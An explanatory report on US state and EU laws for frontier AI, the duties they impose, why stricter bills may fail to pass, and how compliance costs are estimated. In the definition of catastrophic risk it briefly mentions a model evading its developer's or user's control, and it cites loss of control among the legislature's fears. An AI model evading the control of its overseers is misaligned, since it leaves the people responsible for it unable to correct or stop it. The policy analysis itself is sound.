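# Strict AI Regulation, Compliance Costs and What Can Pass into Law

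## What do laws on frontier AI require, and what makes one stricter than another?

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted a statute in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The three states' laws now share one core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the European Union, the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed duties on developers of such models since August 2025.

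Governments could require much more than these laws do. Proposals range from stronger outside checks to government permission before release, and some people want limits on development itself. Stricter duties usually raise compliance cost, which is everything a company gives up to obey a rule, including staff time, fees, computing, delay and legal risk. A common argument in legislatures is therefore that a bill can be too costly to pass, in which case it protects nobody. Opponents reply that "too costly to pass" is often an industry claim, and that a weak law can block a better one.

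### The models and companies these laws cover

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind popular chatbots are examples. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the term this way.

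The state laws define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, but a company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

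The California legislature gave its reasons in the statute. It wanted early warning about the most advanced systems, which it feared could lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need new legislation.

These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;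 or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover biased hiring software or lost jobs, however much harm they do.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and know whether the law will apply. But it is a crude measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated, and that training compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. They would use it only as a first filter. They also caution against general thresholds based on company size, since small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. California's legislature adopted both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, and told a state department to recommend updates every year.

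Outsiders cannot say exactly which models qualify. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to count three models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. But the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. Most likely, public estimates miss some of what the companies train.

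### The duties, from lightest to strictest

Eight duties recur in these laws and in proposals for stronger ones. In rough order of strictness:

1. Publish a safety framework: the company writes, posts and follows its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.
2. Publish a report with each model: at or before release, the company describes the model and summarizes its risk assessments.
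3. Report incidents: the company notifies a government office within a fixed time after a serious safety failure.
4. Protect whistleblowers: the company may not punish safety staff who report dangers or violations, and it gives them a way to do so anonymously.
5. Undergo independent audits: the company pays an outside body to check whether it follows the law and its own safety framework.
6. Submit to government testing: the company gives officials access to a model so that they can measure its dangerous capabilities themselves.
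7. Obtain permission before release: the company keeps a model off the market until an authority approves it.
8. Limit or pause development: the company stops training, or stays under a set ceiling, even if it believes its models are safe.

The ranking is based on how much control the company loses over the decision about a model, and it is only a rough guide to the cost of compliance. CSIS notes, for example, that whistleblower protection is cheap. Some companies may find a short deadline for incident reports more burdensome.

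California's law requires safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The safety framework is the central requirement, and it must address ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, guards unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The company decides how to address each subject. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. California does require each company to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in it violates state law. But a company can promise little, and it can change its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

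Illinois added an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who can read unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements. That is a different and easier question than whether the model is safe, and a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

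Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to compel access to a model to evaluate it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). American companies submit to federal tests by agreement. CSIS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as partners of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that examines models before release.

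None of the three state laws makes a company wait for approval, although OpenAI itself advocated licensing in 2023. New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles a license. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statute lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, none of which would help an official judge whether a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

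The state laws don't limit development either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a related but milder measure, a provision for shutting a model down completely. CSIS found no shutdown provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

### What makes one law stricter than another

Stringency is how much a rule demands, which depends only partly on the type of duty. Two laws can both require incident reports but differ in who must report, how soon, and what happens to a company that fails to report. A fair comparison considers six dimensions: coverage, the content of the duty, deadlines, who verifies compliance, penalties and liability, and the power to stop a release.

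Laws differ in which companies, models and risks they cover. The EU's heavier duties apply by default from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS counts about fifteen models between the two thresholds. The EU's code of practice also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the state laws do not.

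A law can require a developer to produce a document, follow a procedure or achieve a result. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A company could have published every required document on time and still have broken that rule. The amended act drops the prohibition and relies on disclosure.

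Laws on frontier AI can set deadlines for responding to an incident and dates on which duties begin. California gives a company 15 days to respond after it discovers a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours once it has grounds to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A July 2025 draft of California's bill included audits but postponed them until 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. A long postponement can make a demanding duty workable, but it also delays the protection by years.

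Regulators need staff as well as legal powers to verify compliance. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and models. However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

Maximum fines vary widely between jurisdictions. California allows up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million. Liability rules, which are separate from fines, determine whether injured people can sue for compensation. The New York and Illinois laws create no new right to sue, but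 both leave existing remedies in place.

Few regulators have the power to stop a release. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The state laws contain no comparable power, though governments sometimes find one in older laws. In June 2026, CSIS reports, the US federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

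Two invented bills show how a rule can be strict on one dimension and lenient on another.

| Dimension | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | All developers above 10^25 operations |
| Content of the duty | Release no model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and model reports |
| Deadlines | Takes effect in three years | Takes effect in 90 days |
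| Who verifies | An independent auditor, every year | Nobody outside the company |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Power to stop a release | A regulator can block it | None |

Bill A is probably stricter for the largest developers, which already publish safety frameworks voluntarily and could lose far more from a blocked release than from any fine in the table. Bill B is stricter for a company with $50 million in revenue and a model at 5 × 10^25 operations. Bill A does not apply to that company, whereas Bill B gives it 90 days to produce a framework and exposes it to a fine of up to $1.5 million. A lobbyist who calls either bill too strict may be objecting to a single provision, and a sponsor who wants to save the bill can often trade one provision for another.

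### How a US bill becomes law, and what preemption is

Congress and every state legislature except Nebraska's have two chambers, and a bill must pass both in identical words. A member introduces the bill in one chamber, where it goes to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, rewrite the bill or let it die without a vote, which is how most bills end. If the committee approves it, the whole chamber debates it and votes. If the bill passes, the other chamber repeats the process, and the two chambers must settle any differences between their versions. The governor, or the president for a federal bill, then signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they seldom do. In the US Senate, most bills also need the support of 60 of the 100 members to end debate.

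A bill can move at a very uneven pace. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois bill was introduced on January 24, 2025, reached the second chamber on May 21, 2026, and passed eight days later, on May 29. The governor signed it on July 6, Dougherty (2026) reports.

A governor can also change a bill without vetoing it. When New York's Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed those amendments in March 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027.

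A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state rules expressly or by passing a statute that conflicts with them. States have a similar power over their cities. California's law, which itself yields to federal preemption, overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

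Congress can set a federal floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If it sets a low ceiling, or overrides state laws without replacing them, companies end up with fewer duties than before. In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state statutes by executive order. CSIS explains that the administration's December 2025 order instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

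## Why might a costlier bill be less likely to pass?

Suppose an AI company can choose between two safety standards. Under the demanding one, an outside organization audits the company every quarter, and the company may not train a model above a certain size until it presents strong evidence of safety. Under the flexible one, the company audits itself largely as it likes and tells an outside organization only when its auditors find something they consider dangerous. The demanding standard would reduce risk more, but the company will probably choose the flexible one because it costs less. In AI governance, this is called the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff, which means that proposals that would do more good if adopted are often less likely to be adopted.

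A company that pays to meet a voluntary standard also decides whether to accept it, but legislators decide on a bill without paying the cost of compliance. That cost can reduce a bill's political feasibility, meaning its chance of becoming law in a given place and period, only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail. Stricter duties must cost companies more, higher costs must provoke more opposition, and the opposition must be able to defeat bills.

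### A simple model of the tradeoff

If a failed bill changes nothing, the expected benefit of a proposal is the probability that it passes (p) times its benefit if it passes (B). Greater strictness usually raises B and lowers p. A strict bill is therefore the better choice over a weak one only if

p(strict) × B(strict) > p(weak) × B(weak),

which is the same as

B(strict) / B(weak) > p(weak) / p(strict).

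A stricter amendment is worth including if it raises the bill's benefit by a larger factor than it lowers the probability of passage. For small changes, this means the percentage gain in benefit must exceed the percentage loss in probability. An amendment that adds 5 percent to the benefit, for example, must lower the probability by less than about 5 percent of its current value. The best bill is the one at which a little more strictness would raise the benefit and lower the probability by the same percentage.

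The following numbers are invented, and the units of benefit are arbitrary.

| Bill | Benefit if passed | Probability of passing | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Reporting plus audits | 5 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| Permission before release | 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Adding audits multiplies the benefit by 2.5 and divides the probability of passing by about 1.7, so the stricter bill is better. Moving from audits to required permission before release doubles the benefit but divides the probability by about 4.4, so the stricter bill is worse. Percentages would be misleading for this second step, because a 100 percent gain in benefit looks larger than a 77 percent loss in probability.

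If the permission bill's chance of passing were 0.20 instead of 0.08, its expected benefit would be 2.0, and it would move from last place to first. It ranks first at any probability above 0.175. Two people can therefore agree about what each law would do and still back different bills, because one gives the permission bill an 8 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent. Few people can forecast a legislature that precisely. The ranking depends equally on the estimate of benefit. Even at a probability of 0.08, the permission bill would come first if its benefit were 22 instead of 10. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely without such a law may reasonably support the bill even though it is unlikely to pass.

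The model leaves out bills that pass in a weaker form, as New York's RAISE Act did. Suppose the permission bill has an 8 percent chance of passing intact and a 25 percent chance of passing after legislators cut it to reporting plus audits. Its expected benefit is then 0.8 + 1.25 = 2.05, more than any bill in the table. The model also covers only one attempt, but sponsors can reintroduce a defeated bill, and a weak law may keep a stronger one from passing later.

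### Do stricter duties cost more?

Stricter rules often cost more to comply with, but there are exceptions. Whistleblower protection is one, and cybersecurity is probably another. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a very valuable asset, so even a purely selfish company has reason to guard them. A legal duty to do so may add little to what the company would have spent anyway. But a duty that costs little because companies already fulfill it also adds little protection, except at companies that have fallen behind.

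Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject the assumption that safer AI development must be slower. They argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, is more skeptical and lists belief in a "free lunch" among three old fallacies in AI policy proposals. Zhang takes the term "nirvana" from the economist Harold Demsetz, who used it for judging real institutions against an ideal alternative instead of an achievable one.

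The two positions are compatible if they concern different duties. Winter and Bullock's argument requires only that a few cheap, useful measures exist. The tradeoff matters most for duties that take a decision away from the company, such as having to get permission before release. These are hard to make cheap because they involve waiting. An old example from another industry suggests how large such costs can be. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state. The difference came from the administrative costs of Federal Power Commission reviews, including delay.

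### Do higher costs provoke more opposition?

A law can do far more good than harm and still have more active opponents than supporters. For example, a safety law might cost five companies $20 million each and be worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $300 million and the companies would lose $100 million. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon supporting a law worth $1 to them.

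The economist Mancur Olson set out a general theory of this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily work for their common interest, even if all of them would gain, because each receives the benefit whether or not they contribute. A large group therefore has to compel people to contribute or offer members a separate reward. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services.

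Small groups escape much of this problem because each member has a large stake. Olson thought this explained the strength of business lobbies in a democracy, since most industries contain few firms. Of 1,247 organizations in an index of registered lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A very large firm with an interest of its own is a "group of one" and has no other members to organize. Frontier AI is close to this extreme, since the heaviest duties in the state laws fall on a handful of companies.

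Olson also set a limit to the theory. An industry tends to have disproportionate power over questions that matter mainly to itself, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. Business as a whole is poorly organized on broad national questions, so it doesn't necessarily have the same power over them. The developers' advantage may therefore shrink if AI safety becomes a major public issue.

Size can also be an advantage. Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, points out that women and Black Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics. A larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute, and a movement needs only a minimum number of them. A movement for AI legislation can therefore form even if most of the public ignores the issue, as long as a few thousand people care about it intensely.

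Olson's theory is about who organizes, while the political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how the distribution of a policy's costs and benefits shapes its politics. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out Wilson's four types of politics.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
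| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A law against catastrophic AI risk falls under entrepreneurial politics because a few developers pay and the whole population benefits. Such a law needs an entrepreneur, for instance a legislator or campaigner who makes a career of the issue and stirs up a public that would otherwise ignore it. Besides cost, Wilson gave ideas and professional norms a large role, and he considered a single explanation of regulatory politics about as useful as a single explanation of disease.

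Often nobody knows how a bill's costs and benefits will be distributed, a difficulty that the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised and that DeLong considers crucial. People can then oppose a bill because of costs that never arrive. Tullock argues similarly in *Achieving Deregulation* that reforms in general meet strong resistance from those who would lose by them, or merely think they would, unless someone compensates them. For example, a startup far below the thresholds in a frontier AI bill may fight the bill because it expects a later legislature to lower them.

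Official discretion adds to the uncertainty. In 1933 American food manufacturers fought a bill to revise the Food and Drug Act. Burton's *What the Food Manufacturer Thinks of S. 1944* explained that a manufacturer might have objected less if he could have predicted what thoughts would "arise in the bureaucratic mind", but because he could not, he was doing his utmost to defeat the bill.

The policy writer Dean Ball made a modern version of this argument while California's SB 1047 was pending. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* assumes that AI will threaten powerful groups such as teachers, doctors and lawyers within 10 to 20 years, and that regulators respond to political pressure. Ball then imagines an agency that exists to prevent AI catastrophes but finds few to prevent, so its staff look for other ways to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their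 children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' unions press politicians, who turn to the agency, which already regulates the models the parents use. The agency rereads the developers' safety paperwork, decides that the paperwork falls short of a vaguely worded standard, and demands internal records or sues. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers.

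Under the text of SB 1047, the agency could not approve or reject models, but it could change the computing threshold for fine-tuned versions of the largest models. Ball thought that this might let it regulate AI products for schools or law firms. Opponents who find this plausible will count the cost of rules the agency might later add, as well as the cost of the duties in the text. A reader of Hyperdimensional shared the worry but favored passing a minimal law now, arguing that after a scandal, politicians without an agency to turn to would write a new law in a panic, and that it would probably be broader and worse.

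Ball's scenario is a thought experiment, and Wilson's studies of real agencies support only part of it. Wilson found examples of agencies that sought to expand, but he was struck more by how defensive agencies were. According to DeLong, officials most fear a catastrophe that people can blame on them. An official at the Food and Drug Administration therefore worries much more about approving a harmful drug than about the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. An AI regulator with the power to approve models might develop the same bias. It would then be slow and expensive to deal with even if it never sought more power, which gives developers a particular reason to fear rules that require permission before release.

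Some companies welcome costly rules. Stigler argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and especially want the state to keep out new competitors. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, to loads of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two later examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the costly Dodd-Frank financial rules led many smaller banks to exit.

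Stigler's claim is too broad to hold as a general law. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among his article's core weaknesses. Stigler acknowledged that some rules clearly hurt the industry they regulate, but called them exceptional.

The state laws on frontier AI don't fit Stigler's pattern well, because they put most of the burden on the largest developers. Even among large companies, though, one that already pays for outside audits would lose little from a law requiring them, and might gain if a less careful competitor had to pay too. Licensing fits the pattern better, since established companies can more easily afford an approval process than newcomers can. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 is consistent with wanting to keep newcomers out, but it is equally consistent with real concern about the risks.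 Many leaders of AI companies have expressed such concern, and they may oppose a costly duty less if they are given a clear argument that it would reduce a danger they believe in.

### Does opposition defeat bills?

Opponents can block a bill by winning over one person or chamber whose consent it requires, even if they lack a majority in the country. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls these actors veto players. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more with one another, and when each is more united internally. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) identifies the president, the House and the Senate as the veto players under the US Constitution. Britain has a single veto player, while EU laws need the agreement of the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and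 usually of the European Commission.

An invented example shows why a strict bill is at a disadvantage. Strictness runs from 0, which is no law, to 10, which requires permission before the release of any frontier model. The House's ideal law is at 7, the Senate's at 4 and the president's at 2. Each accepts any bill closer to its ideal than no law is. The House therefore accepts every bill on the scale, the Senate any bill below 8, and the president any bill below 4. Ignoring veto overrides, only bills below 4 can pass. A bill at 6 fails, although the House and Senate both prefer it to no law. If the House writes the bill, its best option is to propose one just under 4.

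If the president's ideal moves from 2 to 4, perhaps after a serious accident, the limit rises to 8 and the House can have the law it wants. The same reasoning applies to compliance costs. Making a bill cheaper to comply with helps it pass if the savings win over the least willing veto player, but not if they please only the bill's existing supporters.

Stigler looked for evidence of blocking power in the history of professional licenses, which raise costs for a profession's customers. He argued that when those customers can organize, their opposition will "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation". Veterinarians were the only profession in his main sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Employers also had a reason to resist licensing, and across a wider group of professions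 in 1960, employees made up about 40 percent of workers in licensed professions and 88 percent in unlicensed ones. This evidence is weak, because Stigler admitted that his statistical results on the timing of licenses were not robust, and many other differences between the professions could explain the pattern.

Strong opposition can also shrink a bill without stopping it from becoming law. Peltzman's formal version of the theory, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, concludes that the costs of using the political process limit both the size of the winning side and how much it gains.

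Another objection is that legislators have little reason to care how hard a rule is for companies to follow. They may care much more about whether it sounds good to voters, which is only loosely related to its cost or usefulness. If so, the tradeoff is weaker for laws than for voluntary standards. It still exists because passing a law takes time and political capital that legislators could use for something else, and a good proposal can become a bad one as it moves through a legislature. Legislators may also care about costs indirectly. Stigler warned that large industries denied what they want will work to elect someone more accommodating.

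American environmental law shows that costly rules can pass despite opposition from organized industries. In the decades after 1970, Congress passed laws that forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control, although Olson's theory implies that polluters should usually win, since a few companies pay for clean air and everyone benefits. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, gives much of the credit to political entrepreneurs who could rouse, or threaten to rouse, "inattentive publics", meaning voters who care about an issue but don't follow it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader labeled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and challengers could use those labels against incumbents. Environmental groups copied the method and publicized a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with the worst records. After a few of these campaigns succeeded, the threat of one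 was often enough to sway legislators.

Supporters of these laws also found allies in business. The economist Bruce Yandle called such coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who want bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons and the bootleggers who want it because their legal competitors lose a day's trade. In 1977 environmentalists joined eastern producers of high-sulfur coal to demand that power plants install scrubbers, devices that clean their smoke. The rule protected the market for dirty coal and was worse for both the economy and the environment than the obvious alternatives. American makers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer endorsed the treaty that restricted them, the Montreal Protocol, once they saw that they could profit from it. Wansley (2015) recommends this approach in some cases, advising supporters of public-interest rules to "fight fire with fire"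 when powerful private groups oppose them. But as the scrubber rule shows, a business ally may want a worse law.

Melnick considers the business allies junior partners, who rarely start such policies and cannot sustain them alone. The main support came from environmental groups with large memberships and from a public that favored strict standards even at high cost. Supporters of a frontier AI bill would need comparable backing or a narrower bill.

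Even with these advantages, the environmentalists usually lost before they won. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every two-year session of the 1980s but didn't pass them until 1990. If a bill has a 15 percent chance of passing in each session, and the chances are independent, it has about a 56 percent chance of passing within five sessions. A bill's low chance of passing this year may therefore be a reason to expect a long campaign rather than to write a weaker bill. Five sessions take ten years, however, and how much that delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime.

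## How are compliance costs estimated, and how often are the estimates wrong?

While a bill is pending, nobody can observe what it will cost companies, so supporters and opponents argue from estimates. Most estimates multiply the working hours needed to comply by wages and by the number of companies. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are often guesses, and past forecasts have been both too high and too low.

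### The standard method

European governments usually estimate compliance costs with the Standard Cost Model. It began in the Netherlands as a way to measure paperwork costs, and most EU countries later adopted it and extended it to other compliance costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into ten steps. The method could be used, for example, to estimate the cost of a law that makes ten AI companies send a safety report to a government office every quarter.

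1. List the tasks. Staff gather test results, write the report and have a lawyer check it.
2. Estimate the hours. A normally efficient company needs 40 hours for each report.
3. Multiply by wages. At $100 an hour, a report costs $4,000.
4. Multiply by frequency. Four reports a year cost $16,000.
5. Add outside fees. A consultant charges $20,000 a year, which brings the total to $36,000.
6. Subtract what companies already do. If they would do half of this work without the law, the additional cost is $18,000.
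7. Multiply by the number of companies. Ten companies pay $180,000 a year.
8. Discount future years. A payment due in ten years is a smaller burden than the same payment today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 2 percent, ten yearly payments of $180,000, the first due in a year, are worth about $1.62 million today.

In symbols, the additional cost in one year is

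C = N × (1 − s) × (h × w × f + F),

where N is the number of companies, s the share of the work they already do, h the hours per task, w the hourly wage, f the number of times a year and F the outside fees. To get the present value, analysts divide the cost in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, and add up the years.

Errors in this formula multiply, so if the true hours and wage are both twice the estimates, the labor cost is four times the estimate. The share s needs special care with frontier developers, because the largest ones already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If they already do 90 percent of what a law requires, the additional cost is a tenth of the compliance cost, and if they do only 80 percent, the additional cost doubles. A company in the 90 percent case could truthfully report that it spends $36,000 on a duty that added only $3,600 to its costs.

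An analysis of AI governance for the UK Government lists several effects that a count of compliance costs misses, including higher prices for consumers, a heavier burden on small firms and uncertainty in the market. Such counts also often leave out the cost of delay. A company might spend 500 hours writing an application for permission to release a model, but it could lose far more than the salaries for that work if it then has to wait three months for an answer.

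### Two official estimates

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters. The rule would have required them to report each quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have described their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

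The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. That is about 83 hours per report, or two weeks of one person's time. If the total was right but only five companies had qualified, each would have needed 1,000 hours.

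The department did not convert the hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's estimators used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. Three business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year, at least 17 times the $33,500 figure. No one could check these estimates against actual costs, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final.

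California's estimate is much more detailed. It concerns privacy rules on matters such as the sale of personal data and the use of software in decisions about hiring or loans. These matters are far from catastrophic risk, but the rules require risk assessments and independent audits, as some frontier AI laws do. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) first estimated how many businesses the rules would cover. It counted 24,667 with annual revenue above $28 million and added 27,659 smaller ones that might handle large amounts of personal data, for a total of 52,326.

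After talking to people in the industry, the agency's economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours for its risk assessments in the first year. They took the average wage of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which is about $56.40 an hour. The cost per business is therefore

120 × $56.40 = $6,768,

and for all 52,326 businesses it is about $354 million. The economists did not know how many of these businesses did anything that would require a risk assessment, so they also calculated the cost if 50 percent or 25 percent of them did, which came to $177 million and $89 million. They then averaged the three results to get $207 million. For each later year they assumed 15 to 30 percent of that amount, or $31 million to $62 million.

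The agency counted only the costs that the new rules added to those of existing law. For example, businesses already had to link to their privacy policy on the page where customers download their mobile app, and the new rules required a link inside the app as well. The agency assumed that 43 percent of businesses had an app, that 65 percent of those lacked the link, and that a software developer paid $91.14 an hour could add it in half an hour. This gave a statewide cost of $666,467. The precision of that figure is misleading, since it would double if adding the link took an hour.

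Outside fees added much more to the cost. In preliminary figures from July 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency expected a business's first cybersecurity audit to cost between $40,000 and $363,000, mainly because the business has to hire an independent auditor. In the full assessment, audits accounted for about $2.0 billion of the $3.4 billion first-year cost of all the rules, although fewer than half of the businesses needed an audit. Risk assessments accounted for about 6 percent of the total.

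The assessment concluded that the rules would eventually save far more than they cost, but Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, predicted a substantial net loss for businesses, consumers and governments. In May 2025 the agency reduced the requirements for automated decisions and dropped the provisions on AI, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), so the best-known cost figures are for a stricter draft that never took effect. New obligations under the final rules began on January 1, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025).

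### Rinehart's critique and his language-model estimates

Rinehart thinks California's assessment understates the cost. He objects to averaging the three scenarios, which amounts to assuming, without evidence, that 58 percent of the businesses would need risk assessments. He would rather publish low, middle and high estimates, and he prefers to assume that all 52,326 businesses have to comply. Publishing a range is sound, since an average doesn't show how little the economists knew. But 52,326 was a deliberate overcount. The agency included every business in certain industries, however small, and acknowledged that most of the smallest probably did not handle enough data to qualify. Leaving out those with fewer than five employees would shrink the total by about 40 percent.

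His point about wages is stronger. The assessment assumed that a business's own staff would do the risk assessments, but many small businesses would have to hire someone. Rinehart found a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, which raises the cost of 120 hours from $6,768 to $17,760. He found a rate of $395 an hour, more than four times the official rate, for the programming work that the rules on automated decisions would require.

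Rinehart also estimated the ten-year cost of the risk assessments, discounted at 2 percent, at $4 billion to $7 billion, which appears to be about ten times too high. A cost of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine comes to between $486 million and $765 million, even without discounting. His range of $18 billion to $28 billion for the rules on automated decisions is too high by the same factor. Readers who want to use his work would need to recalculate the totals from his hours and wages.

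As an experiment, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate how many hours the company would need to comply.

| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
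| Commerce reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

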